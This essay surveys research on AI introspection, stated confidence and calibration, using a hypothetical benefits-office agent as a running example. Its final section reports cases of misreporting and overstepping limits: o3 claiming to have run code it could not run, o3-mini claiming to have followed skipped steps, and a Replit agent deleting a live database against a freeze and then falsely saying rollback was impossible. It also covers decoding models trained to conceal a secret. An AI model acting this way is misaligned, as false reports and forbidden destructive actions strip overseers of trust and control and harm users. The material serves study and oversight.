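Most trials still failed. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while strong ones made the concept dominate the answer, as when a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. The models also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, but just 2 of 50 answers seemed to describe the injected concept. An office that asked its agent such a general question would learn very little.

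### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey requires a model's description of its internal state to meet four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude says it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model says it is a language model only because its training taught it to |
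| Internality | The state influences the description without passing through text the model has already written | A model reads its own strange answers and infers that someone has manipulated it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while describing it | A model pushed towards the word "love" begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" |

A reliable report must causally depend on the state it describes. This dependence is called grounding, and injection tests it directly. The fourth criterion is harder to test. A model can say "love" merely because something pushed it towards the word, but it seems to need a further step to answer yes when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought. Lindsey accepts that this evidence is indirect and that he has not found the representation itself.

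Another of his experiments comes closer to asking a benefits agent whether it meant to refuse a claim. He showed a model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked what word came to mind, and filled in "bread" as the model's answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model typically apologised and called the word an accident. But when he injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own. In one case, it invented a short story in which bread came up after a line about a crooked painting.

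Injecting the pattern after the word "bread" had no such effect, so the model seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations. Alternatively, the injection might have changed how the model read the sentence, and the model then inferred what it would have said, although it could still copy the sentence correctly. In either case, its claim to have meant the word depended on its internal state, but it confabulated the explanation. Similarly, the benefits agent could be right that it intended a refusal but wrong about why.

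### Would another observer know as much?

In an earlier test of privileged access, *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did so better than other models trained on the same facts about them, and the researchers concluded that the self-predicting models had privileged access.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models that had no such training. The probability a model gives to a sentence provides ground truth about its knowledge of grammar. Researchers can compare this with the model's answer when they ask it whether the sentence is grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Lindsey reports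 that the Song group also explains the earlier positive result by similarity, since a model predicts similar models better and is most similar to itself.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter outsider test. As Singh and colleagues describe it, a self-report must be more reliable than anything a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. An agent that needed a thousand passes to work out its own likely decision would fail this test if a copy could do the same.

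Singh and colleagues apply the outsider test to two experiments that seemed to show models reading their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences about everyday behaviour according to a pattern in a model's activations. They showed the model some of the labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones, and its accuracy was well above chance. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the codes for the individual words, before the network had processed them. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on a pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

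The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave models a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and asked how strongly they still held the correct belief. Llama 3 70B chose the right level out of three 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the two names in the claim, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. The models may have used introspection in these experiments, but they could have done as well without it.

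### An injected thought or just something odd?

Concept injection passes the outsider test by design, because an observer who sees only the text can't tell that a concept was injected. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as that someone has tampered with them. They compare it to a program that can obtain descriptions of the values it is using. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever they became unusually large could detect injections accurately without representing anything about itself.

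In Lindsey's trials, an injected thought and an unusual state always occurred together, so a correct answer could be a response to either. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injected thought here too. That might be reasonable when the only other answer was that nothing happened. But the models also failed when they could choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no intervention. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

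These results don't show that the models lack introspection. A person who suddenly feels dread may not know whether a drug or a ghost story caused it, but still knows they feel it. Singh and colleagues accept this, and claim only that success in the original test isn't enough to establish introspection. They also couldn't test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can inject concepts into them.

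In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a related gap between detecting an injected concept and identifying it. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but identified only 13.9% correctly, excluding incoherent answers. When it named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were not related to the injected concepts, as they should have been if the models had detected part of the concept.

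The right guesses may not come from introspection either. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, the model detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. Both results suggest that the continuing injection eventually pushed the model into saying the right word. Some of Lindsey's successes may therefore combine a real detection with a word that the injection would have made the model say anyway.

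Even the detections warrant some caution, because at many layers Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At one of the better layers, an injection also led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it can introspect to some extent.

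An alarm that responds to anything unusual could still be useful in the benefits office, because the agent could pass a claim to a caseworker whenever its processing seemed abnormal, even without knowing why. It would be much less useful in an appeal, because the agent might correctly detect a disturbance but wrongly attribute it to the income, much as Qwen said "apple". It might also detect nothing, since an old note in a file is an ordinary input and may not produce an abnormal state.

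### How the network produces a yes

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) examines the mechanism behind these reports, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers found "gate" features that make the model answer no by default when asked whether it detects an injection. An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to say yes. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal level during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

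Naming the concept relies on largely different parts of the network. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal level and wrote the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model, its success rate at naming the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

The model learned to detect injections after its initial training on text, although none of its later training was about injections. Before that, it claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, whose developers publish versions from every stage of training, false alarms disappeared after a stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which was also not about injections.

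Training can also teach a model to deny states it can detect. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They call the rise in false alarms modest, but if 1 conversation in 100 contained an injection, only about 8% of the model's reports of an injection would be correct. A small trained addition to the network did better, raising detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used in its training, with no false alarms.

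Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that their Qwen model denied injections in its answers, although its middle layers contained clear signs of them. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing unusual is happening inside it. However, Lederman and Mahowald point out that a trace of an injection can persist in the activations without the model recognising it.

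Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They gave a model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so it could not learn anything from its own output. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time.

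| Model | Found the right word after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages combine very different results. With shuffled numbers as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. The researchers had also kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so a concept picked at random would probably do worse.

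A general tendency to say yes can't explain how a model names the right word. Zou and colleagues traced this ability to attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. About 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two in a later layer helped choose the word. When the researchers redirected these later heads to another word, the model most often named that word.

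They reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, as long as the report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and the model does more than put the change straight into words. This is partly a disagreement about definitions. A model that can detect where a change occurred clearly has some access to its own activations, but it may not represent the change as something that happened to its own processing, or be able to report an ordinary reason for a decision.

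### Do the decision and the report share computation?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau studied reports about decisions rather than injections. They repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, which used fictional characters' random preferences, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and saved copies of the model during training. An early copy's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the preferences the researchers had set, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

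The researchers wanted to know whether the accurate reports came from the same computation as the choices. They trained the early and late copies a little further on new characters, making 32 pairs of models that chose well but differed in how accurately they reported. They then estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to the choice and to the report. The average similarity between these two sets of contributions was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns.

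In accurate reporters, layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In inaccurate reporters, it mattered most for reporting, but choosing depended most on layer 49. Inaccurate reporters may hold their preferences too late in the network for the parts that produce reports to use them. In support of this explanation, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model led to much more accurate reports than training all of them.

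This method could help an overseer judge a report whose content can't be checked. So far, though, it has distinguished groups of models in only one artificial task, where the accurate reporters all came from one copy and the inaccurate ones from another. A similarity of 0.34 also leaves most of the pattern unshared. And the reports concern general preferences, not the reasons for a particular decision.

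Developers could also train models to report internal facts that can be checked. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trains models that send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, known as experts, to answer questions such as which expert a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat". With 256 experts, a guess would be right 1 time in 256. Geiping reports that models can learn this without losing other abilities, but compares the skill to sensing the position of one's arm and distinguishes it from introspection. Knowing which expert processed the caseworker's note would not tell the agent whether the note caused the refusal.

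### Translating activations into text

An overseer could also leave the model's own account aside and have another network describe its activations. A natural language autoencoder does this with two adapted copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovered activation is close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

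score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Šekrst and Geld report that Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models have reconstruction scores of about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and that each takes input from only one layer.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good score shows that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. Suppose that whenever the old note leads the benefits agent to refuse a claim, the verbaliser writes "income above the limit". The reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase back into the right activation, and the false description would score well. The reconstruction score doesn't require readable English either, so the developers first train the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and then penalise it for drifting too far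 from that style. This may make its descriptions more plausible, but it doesn't check whether they are true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev that illustrates the difference. Descriptions from one such decoder were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activations sorted them into categories better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mostly as confirmation that the cycle of description and reconstruction worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

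The autoencoder's descriptions can still suggest what to investigate. Šekrst and Geld report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in the wrong language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian, which led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another case, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", turned both versions of the description back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

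The second case provides better evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the state and observed what the model did. If a description mentioned the caseworker's note, the benefits office could use the same approach by suppressing that part of the activation and seeing whether the agent still refused the claim.

Decoding a model's activations, unlike asking it questions, doesn't require the model's cooperation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by decoding the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to check whether a decoder adds information to a model's self-report. In one task, the decoder has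 to reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The researchers also asked the model directly, in 32 different wordings, to see whether it could report the language without the decoder.

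## Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

The benefits agent also said it was 95% sure that the refusal was right. Confidence is easier to check than a reason or an injected thought, because we can count right and wrong refusals without looking inside the network.

The office could get a confidence figure without asking the agent for one. If the agent has to write "refuse" or "grant", the office could look up the probability the network gave the token "refuse". It could also run the same claim 20 times and count the refusals. This takes 20 times as much computing, but it works even when the developer hides the token probabilities.

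The agent wrote the 95% figure as text instead of using either method. Researchers call this verbal confidence. Nothing in the network's design ties such text to the token probabilities or to how often the agent would repeat its decision. A typical request, used in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be correct and forbids any explanation.

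### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure it, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × gap between its average confidence and its share right)

The Brier score compares each answer's confidence with its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

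Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties normally count as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

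Suppose two agents each decide ten claims and get seven right. The first says it is 70% sure every time. The second says it is 60% sure of the seven it gets right and 50% sure of the three it gets wrong.

| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Second agent | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help the office decide which three claims to send to a caseworker. The second agent's figures are badly wrong as probabilities, yet the office could find every mistake by reviewing the claims marked 50%. If the pattern held over many more claims, the office could also learn to read "60%" as nearly certain, whereas no such correction would help with the first agent.

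### Separating self-knowledge from skill

A high AUC may only mean that an agent is good at the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns that when one system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than another's, the whole difference may come from skill at the task. Psychologists address this with a measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta d-prime").

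It builds on d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart:

d′ = z(share of entitled claims granted) − z(share of other claims granted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. So an agent that grants 84% of entitled claims and 16% of the others has a d′ of about 2.

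If that agent based its confidence on all the evidence behind each decision, we could predict the pattern of high and low confidence across its right and wrong decisions. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the agent's actual pattern if its confidence used all that evidence. If meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.6, so the agent's confidence reflects less information than its decisions do. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the measure is also independent of any general tendency to give high or low confidence figures.

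In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), models that did better on a related measure gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about (correlation 0.80). Their final accuracy still depended mostly on how accurate they were to begin with.

### From calibrated models to overconfident ones

Early results were encouraging. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, work such as Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions and judged their own answers fairly well. To get that judgement, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and read the probability it assigned to "true". They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before seeing any options.

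GPT-4's answer probabilities were well calibrated after its first stage of training, on text, but became less so after training with human feedback, possibly because such training scores confident answers more highly. Models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

A model's activations may still reveal more about its chance of error than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that read a model's activations while it answered questions with no mention of confidence. The probe could predict how often the model would get each question right over repeated attempts, but the pattern the probe used was almost unrelated to the pattern that set the model's stated confidence.

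### Forecasting success on long tasks

Most of this research used single questions, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on 100 programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. For each task, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, based on the task description and existing code; during the work, based on the steps so far; and afterwards, based on the finished code. The copy could read files but not run tests.

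| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after the work, when told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three were heavily overconfident and barely better than chance at telling successes from failures. Forecasts made beforehand were slightly better at this, although with 100 tasks the differences may be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured the forecaster. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster initially estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the code, but the code failed.

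Claude's average forecast of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters. The later figure was below its actual success rate. The forecast fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so an office that stopped its agent whenever confidence dropped would also stop tasks that would have succeeded.

Telling the forecaster to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the reduction was almost the same for good code as for bad. A simple statistical correction of its original forecasts worked better, leaving a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. Like those of the agent that always said 70%, the corrected forecasts were right on average but hardly separated successes from failures.

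Agents that search the web did much better. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, difficult research questions and had them state their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUC of 0.85 and beat measures based on token probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and test. In the two models where the researchers compared them, it also beat agreement across eight attempts on two of the three tests.

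Halfway through a run, though, no measure had an average AUC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents changing direction. On one test, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes. In one run, an agent looked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during searches it abandoned, then rose to 95% once it had found and checked the right man. The researchers recommend letting an agent finish, then using its final confidence to decide whether it should start again.

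Two differences may explain why these agents assessed themselves so much more accurately than the programming models did. A searching agent can see whether a page matches every detail of the question, whereas the programming models could not see the tests their code had to pass. The searching agents also rated their own runs, while a fresh copy of the programming model, which had not done the work, rated the finished code. Both results suggest that an agent in the benefits office would give more reliable confidence ratings when it can check its decision against something, such as the payslips.

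The programming study used models from late 2025. *AgentTime* (2026) tests how well newer models predict how long a task will take them, rather than whether they will succeed. On 222 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the time in 83% of its forecasts, GPT-6 Astra in 66%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 63%. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their work will take. General optimism about their own abilities would have made the models' forecasts too short, so it probably doesn't explain all of their errors in predicting their own performance.

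### What a rating measures

When a model states a number, it might also be describing a state that the question itself produced. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this for emotional states in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to track wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in the models' activations. In 100 conversations per model, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was right now. They compared each rating with two probe readings, one taken over the model's previous reply and one taken just as it began to answer.

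The probe's reading before the question explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, even among the combinations of model and state where readings and ratings were clearly related. The reading after the question explained 13.6%. Asking the question moved the reading by about three standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. The rating therefore reflected the state after the question more than the state before it, which is presumably what the person asking wanted to know about.

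The ratings did depend on the activations. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along the pattern for a state, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations. But a rating was related more strongly to its own state than to any of the other three states in only 9 of the 32. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of the user. Neither the link with the earlier state nor the specificity of the ratings improved in larger models.

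The study is limited because its probes may track the emotion a reply expresses, and because the researchers used one wording for each state and didn't ask about confidence in an answer. If confidence works the same way, the benefits agent's "95%" may describe its state when asked, and the office may learn little from it about any doubt the agent had while deciding. The office can still compare confidence with outcomes, which it can't do with happiness, and a figure that matches how often the agent is right is useful whatever produced it.

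### Why guessing pays

Models may be overconfident partly because developers reward guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. With a 10% chance, for example, it averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". The 2025 preprint of this work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, lists ten popular tests, nine of which grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

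Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can unintentionally favour models that guess. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect:

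expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). If the tester wants an answer only above some confidence t, the penalty has to be:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

For a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer should lose 1 point. The penalty is 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues gave an equivalent rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, so the instruction had some effect. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a score below zero means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

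They also tried a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

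Developers can also put confidence into the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 if its stated confidence is 100%, and 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 if its stated confidence is 70%, the highest expected reward possible for that answer. The highest expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

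The choice of penalty matters because a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can favor wrong answers. Under this penalty, a model that accurately reports 50% confidence in its answer would score about −0.19 on average, while one that gives an answer certain to be wrong and reports 0% confidence would score zero.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed at least one paragraph the model needed, so it could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. A benefits agent might learn to be less confident when it can't open a payslip. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. In a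 separate experiment on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

The improvement was smaller on six sets of unfamiliar questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised calibration error from the untrained model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward reduced it to 0.21. An average error of 21 percentage points is still far too large for a decision that depends on the difference between 93% and 99%.

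The better figures are also only weak evidence of self-knowledge. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the first model's answers by reading the question and the written reasoning. On the familiar kind of question, the second model did almost as well as the model that rated itself, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.66. On unfamiliar questions, the self-ratings were clearly better, with an AUC of 0.68 against the second model's 0.58.

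### How readers judge a model's confidence

A model's token probabilities can contain information about its accuracy that its explanations don't convey to readers. Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o with the models' usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Confidence figures based on the models' token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers, who couldn't see those probabilities, had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60 and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

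In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Readers were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", as they should have been. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

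The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's token probabilities. In those cases, readers' judgements were better calibrated and better at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, though readers' own answers did not become more accurate. The models are old and most of the readers weren't experts, so a caseworker who knows the benefit rules might do better. A claimant who is refused benefits and given a page of fluent reasons is in much the same position as those readers.

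### When to call in a caseworker

The office can avoid relying on a reader's impression by setting a rule for when a caseworker must review a refusal. Suppose a wrong refusal costs £2,000 and a review costs £40 and always catches the mistake. This is the value of computation again, applied to a single check. Skipping the review is cheaper only if:

(1 − confidence) × £2,000 < £40

The agent should therefore skip review only when it is more than 98% sure. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold. A right decision without review saves £40, while a wrong one costs £1,960 more than a review would have, so the penalty for being wrong is 49 times the gain from being right.

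Now suppose the agent reports 99% confidence in each of 1,000 refusals, so the office reviews none of them, but only 93% are correct.

| | If 99% means 99% | If 99% means 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10 | 70 |
| Cost of those refusals without review | £20,000 | £140,000 |
| Cost of reviewing all 1,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Result of skipping review | Saves £20,000 | Loses £100,000 |

An error of six percentage points turns a saving into a loss five times as large. If reviews caught only 80% of mistakes, the threshold would drop slightly, to 97.5%, and the loss would still be £72,000.

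The office therefore has to test the 99% figure before using it. Having caseworkers review 149 randomly chosen refusals marked 99% would cost £5,960. If they found no errors, the office could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 2%. An agent that was right 93% of the time would make about ten errors in the sample. But even an agent that was right 99% of the time would have only about a 22% chance of making none, so the office would need a larger sample to avoid rejecting a good agent. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the model or the mix of claims changed. The office should test its staff's confidence in the same way, since people in one organisation can differ widely about the same risk, as NASA's engineers and managers did.

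If the test shows that refusals marked 99% are right only 93% of the time, the office may still be able to skip some reviews, provided the agent's figures separate right decisions from wrong ones well. For example, refusals marked 99.9% might be right more than 98% of the time. If the figures separate them as poorly as the programming models' forecasts did, there may be no group of refusals that reliable, and the office would have to review every one.

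## Do AI agents give a true account of what they did?

The benefits agent also wrote that it had read all three payslips, but the log shows that it opened only two. The office can catch this error by checking the log, without reviewing hundreds of refusals or looking inside the network. An agent acts by writing requests, such as "open this file" or "run this program", and other software carries them out and records them. When the agent finishes, it writes a message describing its work. Nothing in the design makes that message match the record, so a model can write "I ran the tests" without having requested them.

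### Code that o3 could not run

In April 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had often claimed in tests to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 supplied one that it said it had generated and tested with a program. The number wasn't prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake and said that the original number was gone. Elsewhere, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer.

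Transluce suggested that training may have rewarded o3 for correct answers without rewarding it for admitting what it couldn't do. It also pointed out that OpenAI's software discarded the model's chain of thought after each reply. When a user later asked how o3 had found the number, the model no longer had its reasoning and could either say so or make something up.

Missing information is a less likely explanation for a case involving o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Halstead and Westover gave it a procedure for finding the factors of a seven-digit number. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model reached an answer by rough checks, realised it had skipped steps it was told to follow, and decided to tell the user it had followed the instructions because it was confident in the answer. Halstead and Westover say they picked this example because it was blatant, but the model often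 made the same claim in other runs. In almost every run, it found no factors and concluded that the number was prime. The number in their example, 6,340,427, is not prime, since it equals 1,861 × 3,407.

### The Replit agent's apology

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

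The public evidence consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and what appear to be screenshots of his chat with the agent, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent accurately reported that it had run commands without permission. But it said that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier state, couldn't help because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin found that the rollback did work, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Replit's guide for new users, which The Stack quotes, states that a rollback reverses database changes.

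The agent also gave a reason for the deletion. It said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, as Fortune (2025) reports. A log could show whether the queries came back empty and whether the deletion followed, but it couldn't show panic. The model had learned from human writing, in which people often explain a blunder by saying that they panicked. The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. (Some of the data may have been older.)

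Lemkin's questions may have shaped these answers. He had the agent rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin also asked it to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea. Doing so also makes the admission weaker evidence, since a model under pressure may agree with whatever the user accuses it of.

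The claim of lasting damage also appears outside the chat. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to "permanent data loss". Lemkin later told Fortune that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim. But o3 defended its false claims when users challenged them, so the dependable check was to try the rollback rather than argue with the agent.

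### Ignorance, incentives or deception

The rollback claim looks most like confabulation. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, so it probably had no information about what a rollback could do and produced a plausible answer. The claim also made the agent's conduct look worse, which would be odd for a lie meant to protect it. Replit responded by giving the agent access to the documentation, which should stop most false claims about rollbacks if missing information was the cause. An agent that was deceiving its user could continue to do so even with the documentation.

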